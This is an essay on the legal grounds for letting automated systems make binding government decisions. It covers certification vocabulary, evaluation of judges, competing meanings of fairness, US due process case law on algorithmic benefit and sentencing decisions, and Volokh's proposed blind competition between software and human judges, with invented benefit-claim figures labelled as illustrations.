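# Legal standards for certifying an automated system as a fair decision-maker

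## What it means to certify an automated decision-maker

Governments make very large numbers of decisions about people's money, liberty and legal status, and they now use software in many of them. In Britain, the Home Office has used a tool to grade visa applications by risk, and the Department for Work and Pensions has used an algorithm to choose which claims for universal credit, a welfare benefit, to investigate. Lord Sales, a UK Supreme Court judge, described both in *AI and Public Law* (Sales, 2025), a lecture to government lawyers, and cited a 2024 survey in which 70 per cent of government bodies were piloting AI or planning to use it. He expected gains in speed and consistency but warned that a mistake in an algorithm can quickly affect a great many people.

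The legal question is what must be shown about an automated system before its decisions should bind people as an official's or a judge's would. Lawyers, engineers and standards bodies have worked on this question, but they use the words "decision", "certified" and "fair" in different senses, and much of their disagreement is about which sense is meant.

### Advising, drafting and deciding

A system that advises gives an official one input to a decision, such as a risk score or a flag on a suspicious document. A system that drafts produces a proposed decision, which an official then signs, edits or rejects. A system that decides alone issues the outcome, and nobody looks at the file unless the claimant complains. An automated adjudicator is a system that applies rules to the facts of a person's case and produces either the decision or a draft that normally becomes the decision. The term excludes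 systems that only advise.

Lawyers often describe the human's role in terms of a loop. A human "in the loop" makes the decision and uses the software as an aid. A human "over the loop" supervises the system but takes no part in individual cases, so from the claimant's side the system decides alone, just as it does when the human is "out of the loop". These categories depend little on how sophisticated the software is. Sales counts a simple computerised decision tree as automated decision-making, and such a tree can decide alone while a far more capable model only advises.

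Drafting is the hard category, because when an official signs nearly every draft unread, the software is in effect making the decisions. English courts addressed the same problem with human advisers long ago. A minister may take advice, but a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice had abdicated the power that Parliament gave to the office. Sales would apply the same reasoning to software, whose use could be lawful where the official can show meaningful oversight of the decision, the authority and competence to change it, and attention to all the relevant data. Meeting this test depends on what officials do with the drafts, so inspecting the software cannot settle it.

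### Certificates and legal power

*Conformity assessment* (2020), from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, sets out the standard vocabulary for checking things against requirements. Its central term is attestation, which means issuing a statement that someone has demonstrated that the requirements are met. The name of the statement depends on who makes it. Suppose a company sells a benefits system to an agency. If the company attests that the system meets the requirements, the statement is a declaration, even if the company hires a consultant who works under its control. The agency can run its own checks before buying, but its approval isn't a certificate either, because it has a user's interest in the result. Certification has to come from a body that is independent of the company and has no such interest. Accreditation is a statement that the certifier is competent, impartial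 and consistent in this kind of work, and a certifier can be accredited without ever having examined the system in question.

All of these statements are relative to a requirement, which ISO/IEC defines as a "need or expectation that is stated". An independent body could legitimately certify a benefits system for data security without examining any benefit decisions. Each certificate has a scope, and a buyer who reads only the word "certified" learns very little.

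The CE marking on European products is the best-known mark that looks like a certificate but isn't one. Quiniou (2020), in *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*, a feasibility study for the Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of courts, noted that manufacturers affix the marking on their own responsibility, as a commitment to comply with the law. The EU AI Act has since adopted it for high-risk systems. Quiniou found no existing certification of AI for courts to copy at the time. He compared self-assessment by makers with assessment by a public body, by approved outside bodies and by monitoring software, and judged self-assessment insufficient on its own for anything as sensitive as justice.

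The study also explains why the type of software matters to a certifier even though it makes no difference to the loop. An auditor can read a decision tree from top to bottom and find a discriminatory criterion in it. But if a system keeps learning after its release, only its fixed parts, such as the data sources and the initial model, stay as they were when the certifier examined them. Quiniou concluded that such systems must be certified continually. ISO/IEC's vocabulary covers this with terms for repeated checks (surveillance) and for suspending or withdrawing a statement that no longer holds.

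Authorisation, the legal act that allows a person or system to make binding decisions, is separate from certification. ISO/IEC notes that a statement of conformity gives no legal guarantee by itself. Sales argues that a public body must first ask whether it has the legal power to automate a decision at all, and existing law may well not supply that power. Under a doctrine from the 1943 *Carltona* case, English courts treat a decision by a minister's officials as the minister's own. Sales warns against assuming that this doctrine extends to software, or that a statute permitting delegation to a person also permits delegation to a machine. An agency might therefore hold a valid certificate for a system it has no power to use. A legislature might also authorise a system that no independent body has tested.

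### How human judges and officials qualify

ISO/IEC and *Conformity assessment*, from the US standards agency NIST, both list persons among the things that can be assessed against requirements. In principle, then, a state could test judges as it tests lifts. In practice, states instead appoint judges with legal training and a suitable record, protect them from outside pressure, require them to give reasons, and let a higher court correct them.

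*Opinion N° 17 (2014) on the evaluation of judges' work* (2014), by the Consultative Council of European Judges, a body of judges that advises the Council of Europe, covers how European countries evaluate judges. Appointment and promotion should rest on objective criteria, in particular ability, integrity and experience. Judges must decide independently and give cogent reasons. The Nordic states, the United Kingdom and Cyprus appoint people who have already succeeded as practising lawyers, while France, Germany and Spain appoint judges at or near the end of their legal education. The Consultative Council thought the first group might have less need for formal evaluation after appointment.

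Judges are generally evaluated only after they start work, if at all. Of the 33 states whose practice the Council described, 24 evaluated sitting judges more or less formally and nine had no formal system. Thirteen gave great weight to the share of a judge's decisions that higher courts reversed. France and Germany disregarded reversals unless they revealed grave mistakes, and Denmark, Luxembourg and Switzerland considered individual evaluation incompatible with judicial independence. Estonia probably came closest to testing accuracy before permanent appointment, since it evaluated judges only at that stage and counted reversals. Reversal rates are a poor measure of accuracy, though, because a wrong decision that nobody appeals counts as correct.

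The Council was wary of scoring judges. It wanted evaluators to assess a judge's method across all their work and leave the legal merits of each decision to the appeal courts. It called reliance on reversal rates problematic, unless the reversals clearly showed that a judge lacked the necessary knowledge of law and procedure, and it warned that bare figures and percentages can create a false impression of objectivity. The United States has gone further for its administrative law judges, who hear disputes inside government agencies. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Performance rating and awards* rule, as it stood in February 2026, an agency "may not rate the job performance of an administrative law judge".

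Whether it is a double standard to demand accuracy figures from software but not from judges depends on why judges are exempt. One of the Council's reasons is that a judge whose promotion depends on a score may start deciding cases to please the scorers. Software has no career to protect, although its supplier can tune a system to a known test to protect a contract. The Council's other reason is that only an appeal can determine whether a decision was legally right. This applies equally to software. If the Council is right, a tester has no independent set of correct answers against which to count errors.

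The substitutes for measurement also work less well on software. Someone who has practised law for twenty years has shown abilities that carry over to the next unfamiliar case, but it is much less clear that a system's success on one kind of file predicts its performance on the next. Appeal corrects decisions one at a time, which suits judges who make different mistakes, but a system repeats the same mistake in every similar case. Sales notes that the Administrative Court, which reviews government decisions in England and Wales, has no formal process for jointly examining claims that arise from one algorithm.

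### Three meanings of "fair"

Fair procedure concerns how the decision-maker treated the person. English administrative law requires the decision-maker to have no stake in the outcome, to hear the right people and, in some circumstances, to give reasons. The American counterpart is due process. Fair procedure is valuable partly because claimants know things that the file omits. Sales adds that being listened to by another human being is valuable in itself because it acknowledges the person's dignity, and cites research linking people's acceptance of official decisions to how fair they think the procedure was.

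Fairness can also mean correct outcomes, so that people get what the law entitles them to. Consistency is often used as a proxy for correctness, but it is a bad one because a system can make the same error every time. A third meaning is equality between groups in some stated statistic, such as the rate of wrongful refusals, meaning decisions that deny people something the law entitles them to. The meaning of "bias" depends on which kind of fairness is at issue. To a lawyer thinking about procedure, a biased judge is one who cannot judge objectively, for instance because of a stake in the result. A statistician would call a system biased if its errors fell disproportionately on one group, even if it had no stake in the result.

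In this invented example, an agency decides 100,000 benefit claims a year, and its officials wrongly refuse 8 per cent of claimants. They telephone each claimant before refusing and give reasons afterwards. A proposed system would decide alone from the claim form and send a letter stating only the result. In trials it wrongly refuses 5 per cent. At that rate it would wrongly refuse 5,000 claimants a year, including 3,000 of the 6,000 seasonal workers who apply, because it treats a good month's pay at harvest time as if they earned it all year. The officials' mistakes fall evenly on all claimants. The example leaves out the opposite error of paying people who are not entitled.

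| Wrongful refusals a year | Officials | Proposed system |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 claimants | 8,000 (8%) | 5,000 (5%) |
| 6,000 seasonal workers | 480 (8%) | 3,000 (50%) |
| 94,000 other claimants | 7,520 (8%) | 2,000 (2.1%) |

The agency should adopt the system if the standard is correct outcomes, because it spares 3,000 people a year a wrongful refusal. Equality between groups requires the agency to reject it, because a seasonal worker's risk of wrongful refusal rises from 8 per cent to 50 per cent, more than twenty times the risk everyone else then faces. The system also fails on fair procedure, which the table does not measure, because it refuses people without hearing from them or telling them why. Many seasonal workers could have corrected the mistake in a sentence if they had been asked. The procedural verdict would change if the system gave claimants its provisional reasoning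 and someone considered their replies, even if the error rates stayed the same.

A sensible agency might split the work, with officials deciding seasonal workers' claims and the system deciding the rest. Wrongful refusals would drop to 2,480, and no group would do worse than before. A certifier could limit a certificate in the same way. But seasonal workers would still face nearly four times the risk of other claimants (8 per cent against 2.1), and the other 94,000 would still get a bare letter. The split also depends on somebody having thought to count seasonal workers separately. Sales doubts that anyone could easily detect a bias of this kind in an opaque system before it had made many decisions.

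### Rival grounds for authorisation

The agency still has to justify treating the system's refusals as binding, and there are six main views on whether and how it can. The first requires fair procedure, meaning that claimants get notice, a real chance to answer and an impartial decision with reasons. The second relies on measured performance, so the agency would test the system against its officials on the same files and authorise whichever makes fewer mistakes. The third relies on controlled design, which covers how the supplier built the system and keeps it in check through data, documentation, records and human oversight. The fourth and simplest ground is legal permission, since a legislature can enact that a computer may take this kind of decision. The fifth view is that judging people is a task for human beings, so the system may help a judge but can never be one. The sixth is that the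 system's authority could come from consent, since the parties to a dispute might agree to accept its ruling.

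## Fair procedure as the ground: what due process requires

A court's judgment binds the loser even if it is wrong, until a higher court overturns it. The best argument for grounding authority in procedure starts from this fact. If judgments were binding because they were correct, people who sincerely believed that the judge had erred would have no reason to comply, and most people who lose a contested case believe this. On the procedural view, losers have to accept the result because of how the judge reached it. They knew the case against them, could answer it before someone with no stake in the outcome, and received reasons they could attack on appeal.

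A hearing also draws on what claimants know. In the invented benefits case, it would have let seasonal workers correct the system's mistake about harvest pay. People have a legitimate complaint when nobody properly considered their case, even if the decision turns out to be right. An official who refuses a claim by tossing a coin has wronged the claimant, even if the claimant had no legal right to the money.

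Fair procedure is not enough on its own, because a courteous and impartial official who got half of all claims wrong would soon lose any authority. Defenders of procedure reply that notice, hearings and reasons tend to produce accurate decisions. That is often true, but if accuracy is what justifies these procedures, an agency could replace them with any more accurate method. American judges have been arguing about due process in roughly these terms since 1970.

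### A hearing before the money stops

In 1968 New York City's procedure for ending welfare payments began with a caseworker discussing any doubts with the recipient. A supervisor then sent the recipient a letter giving the reasons. The recipient had seven days to ask a higher official to review the file and could send in a written statement, but could not appear before that official in person. A full hearing was available only after the payments had stopped. Juan DeJesus, one of twenty people who sued, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for a drug addiction that he said he did not have.

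In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court held, in a majority opinion by Justice Brennan, that the city had to give welfare recipients timely notice, with detailed reasons, and a hearing before ending their benefits. Recipients had to be allowed to present their case orally, question the witnesses against them, and bring a lawyer if they could get one. The decision-maker had to be impartial and could not have taken part in the decision under review. The decision had to rest solely on the law and the evidence from the hearing, and had to include a brief statement of reasons.

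Brennan based his argument on the recipients' circumstances. Somebody who loses welfare by mistake may have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. He thought most recipients lacked the education to write effectively, and that a written statement does not let people adapt their argument to what seems to concern the decision-maker. Hearings therefore had to fit "the capacities and circumstances of those who are to be heard". Justice Black objected in dissent that the government would have to keep paying people it believed ineligible and would rarely get the money back. He also thought the result rested only on the majority's idea of a fair and humane procedure.

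In *Goldberg*, Brennan gave the hearing a single function, to protect recipients against a mistaken termination. He also wrote about the nation's commitment to human dignity, but as a reason for paying welfare without interruption. *Goldberg* therefore gives less support than one might expect to the idea that a hearing has value apart from accuracy.

The Court was not considering automated systems, so the ruling's implications for them are a matter of inference. A program that applies written rules to a claimant's answers could easily base its decisions only on the law and the evidence. A model whose refusals depend on patterns in other people's files could not, because the claimant never sees that material and cannot answer it. Brennan's objection to written submissions might favour conversational systems, which, unlike a form, can ask a confused claimant follow-up questions and tell her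 which points matter. But the rule against deciders reviewing their own work would presumably stop an agency from offering a second run of the same model as the review.

### Weighing accuracy against cost

Six years later the Court took a narrower view of what claimants were due. Eldridge had received federal disability benefits since 1968, originally for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, collected reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and sent him a letter saying that it thought his disability had ended, giving its reasons and inviting further evidence. Eldridge disputed one point and replied that the agency already had enough evidence to establish his disability. The agency then ended his benefits. He could get a full hearing only afterwards, and people in his position waited more than a year for the result.

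In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the majority upheld this procedure. It told courts to consider three factors:

- the private interest that the decision affects;
- the risk of a mistaken decision under the existing procedure, and the probable value of any extra safeguard;
- the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would cost.

Read as a cost-benefit rule, this requires a safeguard if the mistakes it prevents do more harm than the safeguard costs. The Court thought that disability recipients usually needed the money less urgently than welfare recipients, since their benefit did not depend on financial need. It expected few errors because most cases turned on doctors' written reports, and claimants' representatives could read the file and answer the agency's provisional reasons. Hearings on demand would also have meant paying many ineligible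 people until their cases were decided. Brennan, now in dissent, called the claim of limited hardship speculative, noting that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

The two sides disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that claimants who appealed to a hearing after a failed reconsideration won 58.6 per cent of the time. The system eventually reversed 12.2 per cent of all benefit denials, or 3.3 per cent excluding reversals at the reconsideration stage, which typically took only two months. Not all of these reversals showed that the original denial was a mistake, because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. The Court treated the figures as relevant but said that bare statistics rarely measure the fairness of a process. Anyone who wants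 to certify a system by its error rate also has to choose which decisions to count in the denominator.

The benefits agency from the earlier example can show how the weighing works. Suppose its 100,000 claims are annual renewals, since both *Goldberg* and *Mathews* concerned people already receiving payments. The agency wants its system to decide alone and send a bare refusal. A claimant argues that due process entitles her to see the system's provisional reasons and reply to an official before her payments stop. The benefit is $100 a week, and claimants would have two weeks to reply. The system refuses 20,000 claims, 15,000 of them rightly, and only 500 of those 15,000 come from seasonal workers. Replies would come from 3,000 seasonal workers and 5,000 others, and each would cost $20 in an official's time. All these figures are invented.

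| | Seasonal workers | Other claimants | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals by the system | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Corrected after a reply | 2,400 | 200 | 2,600 |
| Cost of officials' time | $60,000 | $100,000 | $160,000 |
| Payments to ineligible people while they wait | $100,000 | $2,900,000 | $3,000,000 |
| Cost per corrected refusal | $67 | $15,000 | $1,215 |

A wrongly refused claimant loses $5,200 over a year if nobody corrects the mistake. Across all claims, the safeguard is worth having because it costs $1,215 for each mistake it corrects. But almost all the benefit goes to seasonal workers, and for everyone else the safeguard costs nearly three times what it saves.

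Whether due process requires the safeguard depends on which claimants the court considers. In *Mathews* the Court said that due process rules should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". A judge who pictured the typical claimant might refuse the safeguard to everybody, since 94 per cent of claimants are not seasonal workers, while a judge who treated seasonal workers as a separate class would grant it at least to them. The second approach seems better, because the Court itself distinguished disability from welfare by the kind of question each programme raised, and irregular earnings raise a different question from steady ones. Even with the safeguard, 600 of the 6,000 seasonal workers would be wrongly refused, a rate of 10 per cent, which is slightly worse than the 8 per cent under the officials.

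### What the weighing leaves out

The calculation in *Mathews v. Eldridge* includes only errors and money. Robert Summers, an American legal philosopher, had already argued in *Evaluating and Improving Legal Processes* (1974) that procedures have values independent of the outcome, such as participation and respect for dignity. Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, made a related criticism of the ruling in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication in Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). He argued that the Court had adopted a way of calculating without a theory of what due process is for, and so had neglected values such as dignity and equality.

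If an automated adjudicator never made a mistake, a hearing would have no value under *Mathews*, because there would be no errors for it to prevent, and the agency could deny claims without hearing from the claimants. If dignity matters independently of accuracy, claimants should still get a hearing, or at least an explanation. The difference between these views had little practical effect while human officials made many mistakes, but it matters more as automated systems become more accurate.

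Defenders of the Court have a good legal reply. The majority wrote that the government must hold some form of hearing before it finally takes a person's property, and that the essence of due process is notice of the case and an opportunity to meet it. The weighing therefore decides when the hearing takes place and how elaborate it is, not whether there is one. Dignity also doesn't tell an agency whether a claimant should get five minutes or an hour, or whether a reply by letter is enough. The Court added that the cost of more procedure may come out of the pockets of the deserving, since welfare budgets are limited, and a wrongful refusal is an affront to dignity too.

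These replies count against requiring expensive hearings but not against requiring a modest minimum. Dignity can explain why people should keep a right to some hearing even if a system stopped making mistakes, which accuracy alone cannot. It is probably best to treat dignity as a reason to guarantee everyone a minimum hearing, and to use the cost-benefit weighing to decide on anything more. This is a reading of the cases, and the Court has not adopted it in these terms.

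### Who may decide

*Goldberg* required an impartial decider without saying how qualified that person had to be. The Court addressed qualifications in cases about officials who were not ordinary judges. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), a man arrested for impaired driving challenged his warrant because a court clerk with no legal training had issued it. Tampa allowed such clerks to issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the warrant. It held that a person who issues warrants must be "neutral and detached" and able to decide whether there is probable cause, meaning adequate grounds to suspect an offence. The clerks had no connection with the police or prosecutors, and the Court presumed that they could recognise probable cause in cases such as trespass and drunkenness, since lay jurors decide harder questions every day.

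A test of neutrality and capability does not seem to exclude machines, but applying it to them would be an inference. The Court had people in mind, and it left undecided whether a state could give the power to someone entirely outside the judicial branch. It also presumed from the nature of the clerks' job that they were capable. That presumption is reasonable for an adult who works in a court, but less so for software, whose skill may not carry over from one kind of file to the next. A state would probably have to prove by testing that a system was capable, which would make measured performance a procedural condition on who may decide.

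The police judge in Lynch, Kentucky, was C. B. Russell, a coal miner with no legal training. He denied Lonnie North, who was charged with drunk driving, the jury trial that state law allowed, and sentenced him to thirty days in jail. Kentucky's attorney general later conceded that a first offence did not carry imprisonment. In *North v. Russell* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court nevertheless upheld Kentucky's use of judges who were not lawyers, because every defendant could have an entirely new trial before a judge who was. Justice Stewart dissented, arguing that a defendant's right to a lawyer means little if the judge cannot understand the lawyer's arguments.

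The Court did not decide whether a lay judge could conduct the only trial a defendant gets. A petition from Montana asked the Supreme Court to rule on that question. The Sixth Amendment Center's *Should non-lawyer judges be sending people to jail?* lists eight states, including New York and Texas, where a lay judge can jail people whose only recourse is an appeal on the written record. The ABA Journal's *Can a nonlawyer judge send you to jail?* reports that 14 other states offer a new trial.

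By analogy, an agency might let software make the first decision if everyone it refuses can demand a new one from a qualified person. An official who starts from the system's draft and looks for errors would not meet that condition, because in Kentucky the second trial started the case over. The Court also assumed that police judges would tell defendants about their right to a new trial, and defendants had only 30 days to claim it. The analogy is weaker where most refused claimants would never learn that they could demand a new decision.

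Impartiality was the main issue in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982). Private insurers processed certain Medicare claims for the federal government, 158 million of them in 1980. When an insurer refused a claim of $100 or more, the claimant could have a hearing before an officer chosen by the insurer, with no further appeal. A lower court had held that this violated due process. Five of the seven past and present hearing officers at one insurer, Blue Shield, were its current or former employees. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. It presumed that the officers were unbiased and required the challengers to show a conflict of interest. They could not, because the insurers paid claims with federal money and gained nothing by refusing them. The Court also rejected the argument that unqualified officers were making the decisions less accurate.

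The same presumption would be hard on people who challenge software, because a claimant can ask where a hearing officer used to work but usually cannot inspect a model. It also concerns only bias in the legal sense, so evidence of unequal error rates would not rebut it. A challenge based on the supplier's contract is more promising. The Court has long disqualified mayors who sat as judges and benefited from the fines they imposed, as it recalled in *North*. A supplier that earned a share of the money its system saved would have a similar financial interest in having claims refused.

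### Formulas in place of findings

A computer program is in some ways a very long list of rules, and the Court has approved the use of a list of rules to decide disability claims. Until 1978, the government usually called a vocational expert to testify whether a claimant who could no longer do her old job could do other work. Experts often treated similar people differently. The government replaced their testimony with a published grid of rules that stated whether enough suitable jobs existed for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience.

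Carmen Campbell, a 52-year-old hotel maid with a bad back, lost her claim under the grid. An administrative law judge heard evidence about her and found that she could do light work. He then applied the grid's rule for people with her characteristics, which established that such jobs existed. An appeals court objected that nobody had named a job she could do. In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court sided with the government. It reasoned that deciding what a claimant can do requires evidence about that person at a hearing, but the number of jobs in the national economy is the same for everybody, so the agency could settle it once, in a public rulemaking. Claimants could still offer evidence that the grid did not fit them.

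This is probably the most useful of these precedents for automation, although the Court was discussing a printed table. A program that encoded the published grid and applied it to facts found at a hearing would differ little from the administrative law judge's last step. The reasoning would not cover a model that predicted whether a claimant was disabled from thousands of past files. Such a model merges the general question with the individual one, and the public has never had a chance to comment on its rules. In the benefits case, treating harvest pay as year-round income is a general rule that the agency might lawfully adopt. But seasonal workers would need a way to show that the rule did not fit them, which a bare refusal letter does not provide.

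Even ordinary software can fail these conditions. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) describes a benefits system in Colorado that applied more than 900 rules that the public never had a chance to comment on. Some contradicted the law. The system ended Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, for breast cancer patients because of income and asset limits that no statute authorised.

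### Lawsuits over automated decisions

Idaho's health department used a formula to set the annual care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities. The department cut many budgets without a meaningful explanation, and recipients sued. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal district court held that the formula violated due process because its results were arbitrary. The department had gathered records to build the formula, then discarded most of them as incomplete or unbelievable. The court also criticised the appeals process because recipients had no written standards to argue from and often had no suitable person to help them. The state had to fix the formula and the appeals process. It could keep using a formula, and the court did not say how accurate a new one had to be.

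Arkansas had similar trouble after it replaced nurses' home assessments with an algorithm. As Calo and Citron recount, the system reduced one amputee's care because he had no "foot problems". A federal court stopped the state from using it after officials admitted that they did not know how it worked.

The Houston school district rated teachers with a statistical model that estimated how much each had raised pupils' test scores, and it wanted to dismiss most of those with poor ratings. The software company kept its method secret. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge allowed the teachers' procedural due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. He rejected their argument that the model was too irrational to use at all. He did not order the company to reveal its method,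 but said that if the method had to stay secret, the district would have to stop using it to dismiss people. The parties then settled, so no trial established how much a teacher must be able to see.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court reached the opposite result on a similar kind of secrecy, finding no violation of due process. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to charges connected with a drive-by shooting. In sentencing him to six years in prison, the trial judge mentioned his high score on COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The company would not disclose how COMPAS weighted its factors, but Loomis could check the answers that went into his score, and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court said that a judge could not use a score to determine whether a person went to prison or for how long, and it required written warnings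 about the tool's limits. It did not decide what would happen if a judge did rely on the score. Whether COMPAS treats Black and white defendants equally is a separate dispute.

The Houston and Wisconsin cases differ partly in how the score was used. A Houston teacher could lose a job over a score, whereas a Wisconsin defendant's score was officially one consideration among several. Checking the inputs also helped Loomis less than it seems, because a score based on accurate inputs can still be wrong if the weights are badly chosen. On this reasoning, due process depends heavily on whether the judge really treats the score as advice, and written warnings are weak evidence of that.

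The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira uses *Loomis* to argue that judicial power depends on giving reasons, in an article whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026). He holds that a court can bind the parties only if somebody can defend a justification specific to their case, and that statistical systems cannot supply one however accurate they are. Leis's *Judicial Review of Commissioner HAL 9000* (2023) makes a related point about appeals, that judges cannot examine an opaque model's reasoning as they can an administrative law judge's. Both points apply most strongly to scoring models. A program that follows written rules can report which rule and fact led to a refusal. Current language models can also write case-specific reasons, but a court would need some assurance that those reasons produced the result.

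Between 2013 and 2015, the system that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud often decided cases without a human. Many people never saw the accusation because the agency sent its questions to online accounts that they no longer checked. It treated their silence as grounds for a finding of fraud, then demanded heavy penalties. According to Ho, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation as Due Process*, the system accused nearly 40,000 people and was wrong 93 per cent of the time. They conclude that due process itself obliges agencies to measure how well their systems perform.

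In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), a federal appeals court let claimants pursue due process claims against agency officials. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), Michigan's Supreme Court held that claimants could seek damages from the state under its own constitution, and the state agreed to pay $20 million. Neither ruling followed a trial. They confirm that the government owes people notice and a hearing when it uses software to accuse them, but they do not decide whether an automated finding of fraud would be lawful if everyone had received notice.

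The claimants in these cases succeeded because agencies had failed to explain their decisions, could not check their own results, or gave people no workable way to object. These are traditional procedural faults, and a better-run system could avoid them. None of the courts held that decisions may not be automated.

### Notice, records and the right to contest

Danielle Keats Citron had identified most of these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008). Programmers had written legal errors into benefits systems, the systems kept no record of how they reached a decision, and officials at hearings tended to defer to the computer. She proposed that systems keep audit trails of the facts and rules behind each decision, so that agencies could give claimants proper notice. She also proposed that hearing officers explain why they relied on a computer's findings, and that agencies not automate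 decisions that call for discretion.

Citron also saw that the *Mathews* balancing test works badly for software if a court considers one claimant at a time. Hiring an expert to examine a program seems too expensive in a dispute over a single benefit, but one faulty rule may harm thousands of people. If an expert took 200 hours to find the harvest-pay mistake in the invented case, that would be four minutes for each of the 3,000 seasonal workers harmed.

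Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), propose an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process and already recognised in some form in European Union law. In their scheme, legislators can write the right as a rule, with fixed steps and deadlines, or as a looser standard that leaves the details to whoever runs the system. Fixed steps are easier for claimants to use and for regulators to check, while a standard works better in unusual cases. Legislators can also confine the right to procedure or add substantive grounds on which a challenger is entitled to win. The Due Process Clauses bind only governments, but a statute of this kind could also protect people against private lenders and employers.

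A right to contest a decision is of little use if nobody can reconstruct how it was made. Landau, Dempsey and colleagues (2024) therefore recommend in *Challenging the Machine* that a government system produce the same output from the same inputs when somebody challenges it, which requires the agency to keep old versions and records. This constrains the use of language models, which can answer the same question differently on different occasions unless the operator controls for it. They also want agencies to notify the public before adopting a system, and to tell each person that software played a part and what they would need to show to contest the result. Some techniques may be incompatible with effective challenge, and they say agencies should not use those. An agency should also be ready to withdraw a system after launch if people cannot contest its decisions, even if it has spent a great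 deal on it.

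## Measured performance as the ground: tests against human judges

An agency that withdraws a system because people cannot contest its decisions protects the claimants who would have won a challenge, but it may harm others. In the hypothetical benefits case, if the agency keeps using officials because the system gives no reasons for its decisions, 3,000 more people a year miss out on benefits they are legally entitled to. People who think accuracy should settle the matter would ask how the agency could justify to those 3,000 its choice not to use a system it knew would make fewer mistakes.

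Software is also much easier to test than a judge. An agency can run a system on thousands of closed files, change one fact in each, and run it again without affecting anyone's benefits. States rely on a judge's training and character partly because they have little else to go on, so it seems odd to insist on similar credentials for software when its performance can be measured directly.

*Assessing Automated Administration* (Coglianese and Lai, 2022) compares automated systems with the officials they would replace. Officials forget things, get tired, favour evidence that confirms their beliefs, and judge people differently by race. Groups often do worse than individuals, because members hide their doubts to preserve agreement or leave the work to others. Software has faults too, including any bias in the records it learns from, but it applies one method to every file, and correcting one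 program may be easier than retraining thousands of officials. Coglianese and Lai conclude that an agency should ask whether a particular tool does better than people at a particular task, and they find no inherent barrier in US law to using one that does.

Most of the examples of software beating people are predictions, such as which factories are breaking pollution rules, and an inspector can check those by visiting the factory. Usually nothing happens after a benefits decision to show whether it was right, so a case based on performance needs some other way to compare the software's decisions with people's.

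### A blind competition

The American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed one. Volokh (2019), in *Chief Justice Robots*, named it the Modified John Henry Test, after the railway worker of American legend who raced a steam drill and won, then died from the effort. The railway could not have hired a whole team of John Henrys, so the drill only had to beat the average worker. Applied to judges, the test has four steps:

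1. The organisers recruit about ten average performers from the group that the system would replace.
2. The system and the human contestants all do the same ten or so tasks, such as writing opinions in the same cases.
3. A panel of about ten experts, perhaps retired judges, grades the work without knowing which contestant is the machine.
4. The system passes if it does at least as well as the average human contestant.

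A system meant for a trial court would compete against ordinary trial judges, and one meant for the Supreme Court against experienced appellate judges. How the system works doesn't matter to Volokh. He imagines one machine that applies programmed legal rules and another that generates millions of opinions and screens them against the precedents. He would prefer the second if its opinions did better, even though it does not follow rules in any ordinary sense.

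The panel grades opinions on persuasiveness because Volokh doubts that anyone could write an answer key. Experts disagree about what the law requires, and a single expert may think several answers are defensible. But each grader can say whether an opinion convinced them that its result was right. Volokh points out that litigation already works this way, since the side that persuades the judge wins. The machine could be built to meet this criterion by writing the best opinion it can for every possible result and then adopting the most convincing one.

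He would test fact-finding differently. Contestants would watch recorded testimony and read documents from cases in which the organisers knew the truth, for instance because irrefutable evidence turned up later. The panel could then count right and wrong answers.

Volokh's competition was a thought experiment, written when he thought AI legal analysis was in its infancy. Language models now write fluent legal opinions, so a court system could hold the competition, but it would need far more than ten tasks. To be reasonably sure of detecting the difference between an 8 per cent error rate and a 5 per cent one, the agency would need each side to decide roughly a thousand claims. Ten randomly chosen claims would also have a 54 per cent chance of including no seasonal workers, so the panel might never see the system's worst mistake.

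### From drafting to deciding

Volokh would promote a system in stages. It would first draft opinions that reach whatever result the judge has chosen, and then also recommend results. If judges almost never had to revise its drafts, and it also passed the blind test, he would let it decide. He compares this to a law firm that reviews every brief a junior lawyer writes until it evaluates the lawyer for partner and promotes them, and then relies on that one evaluation. In his view, a drawback of keeping a human judge in charge is that the judge's prejudices can affect the result.

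A record of accepted drafts is weaker evidence than it seems, since judges who sign without reading produce the same record as judges who check everything and find no mistakes. Volokh suggests a better check for legal briefs, which an agency could adopt. Blind graders would compare the machine's unedited work with the same work after a human had edited it. If they saw no difference in quality, the human review would add nothing. The system's promotion should also lapse when the supplier changes the model, because the updated system has not passed the test.

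Volokh would expect more written opinions from machines than from human judges, who often rule in a single line. People accept those rulings partly because they trust the judge's character and oath. A machine has neither, so its written justifications are all that could make people accept its decisions. He does not require a justification to describe how the machine reached the result, and he notes that human judges often cannot explain their own decisions either. Leaving out this requirement is a weakness for anyone who also cares about fair procedure, because a claimant can refute the stated reason on appeal, but if something else caused the refusal, the agency still won't know what to fix and the next claimant will face the same problem.

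He accepts that the US Constitution contemplates human judges in the federal courts, so replacing them would require an amendment. He expects automated arbitration to come first, because parties can agree to it. A consumer group and a business group could choose test cases together, agree on an acceptable range of results for each, and endorse an arbitrator whose decisions stayed within those ranges.

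### The robot umpire

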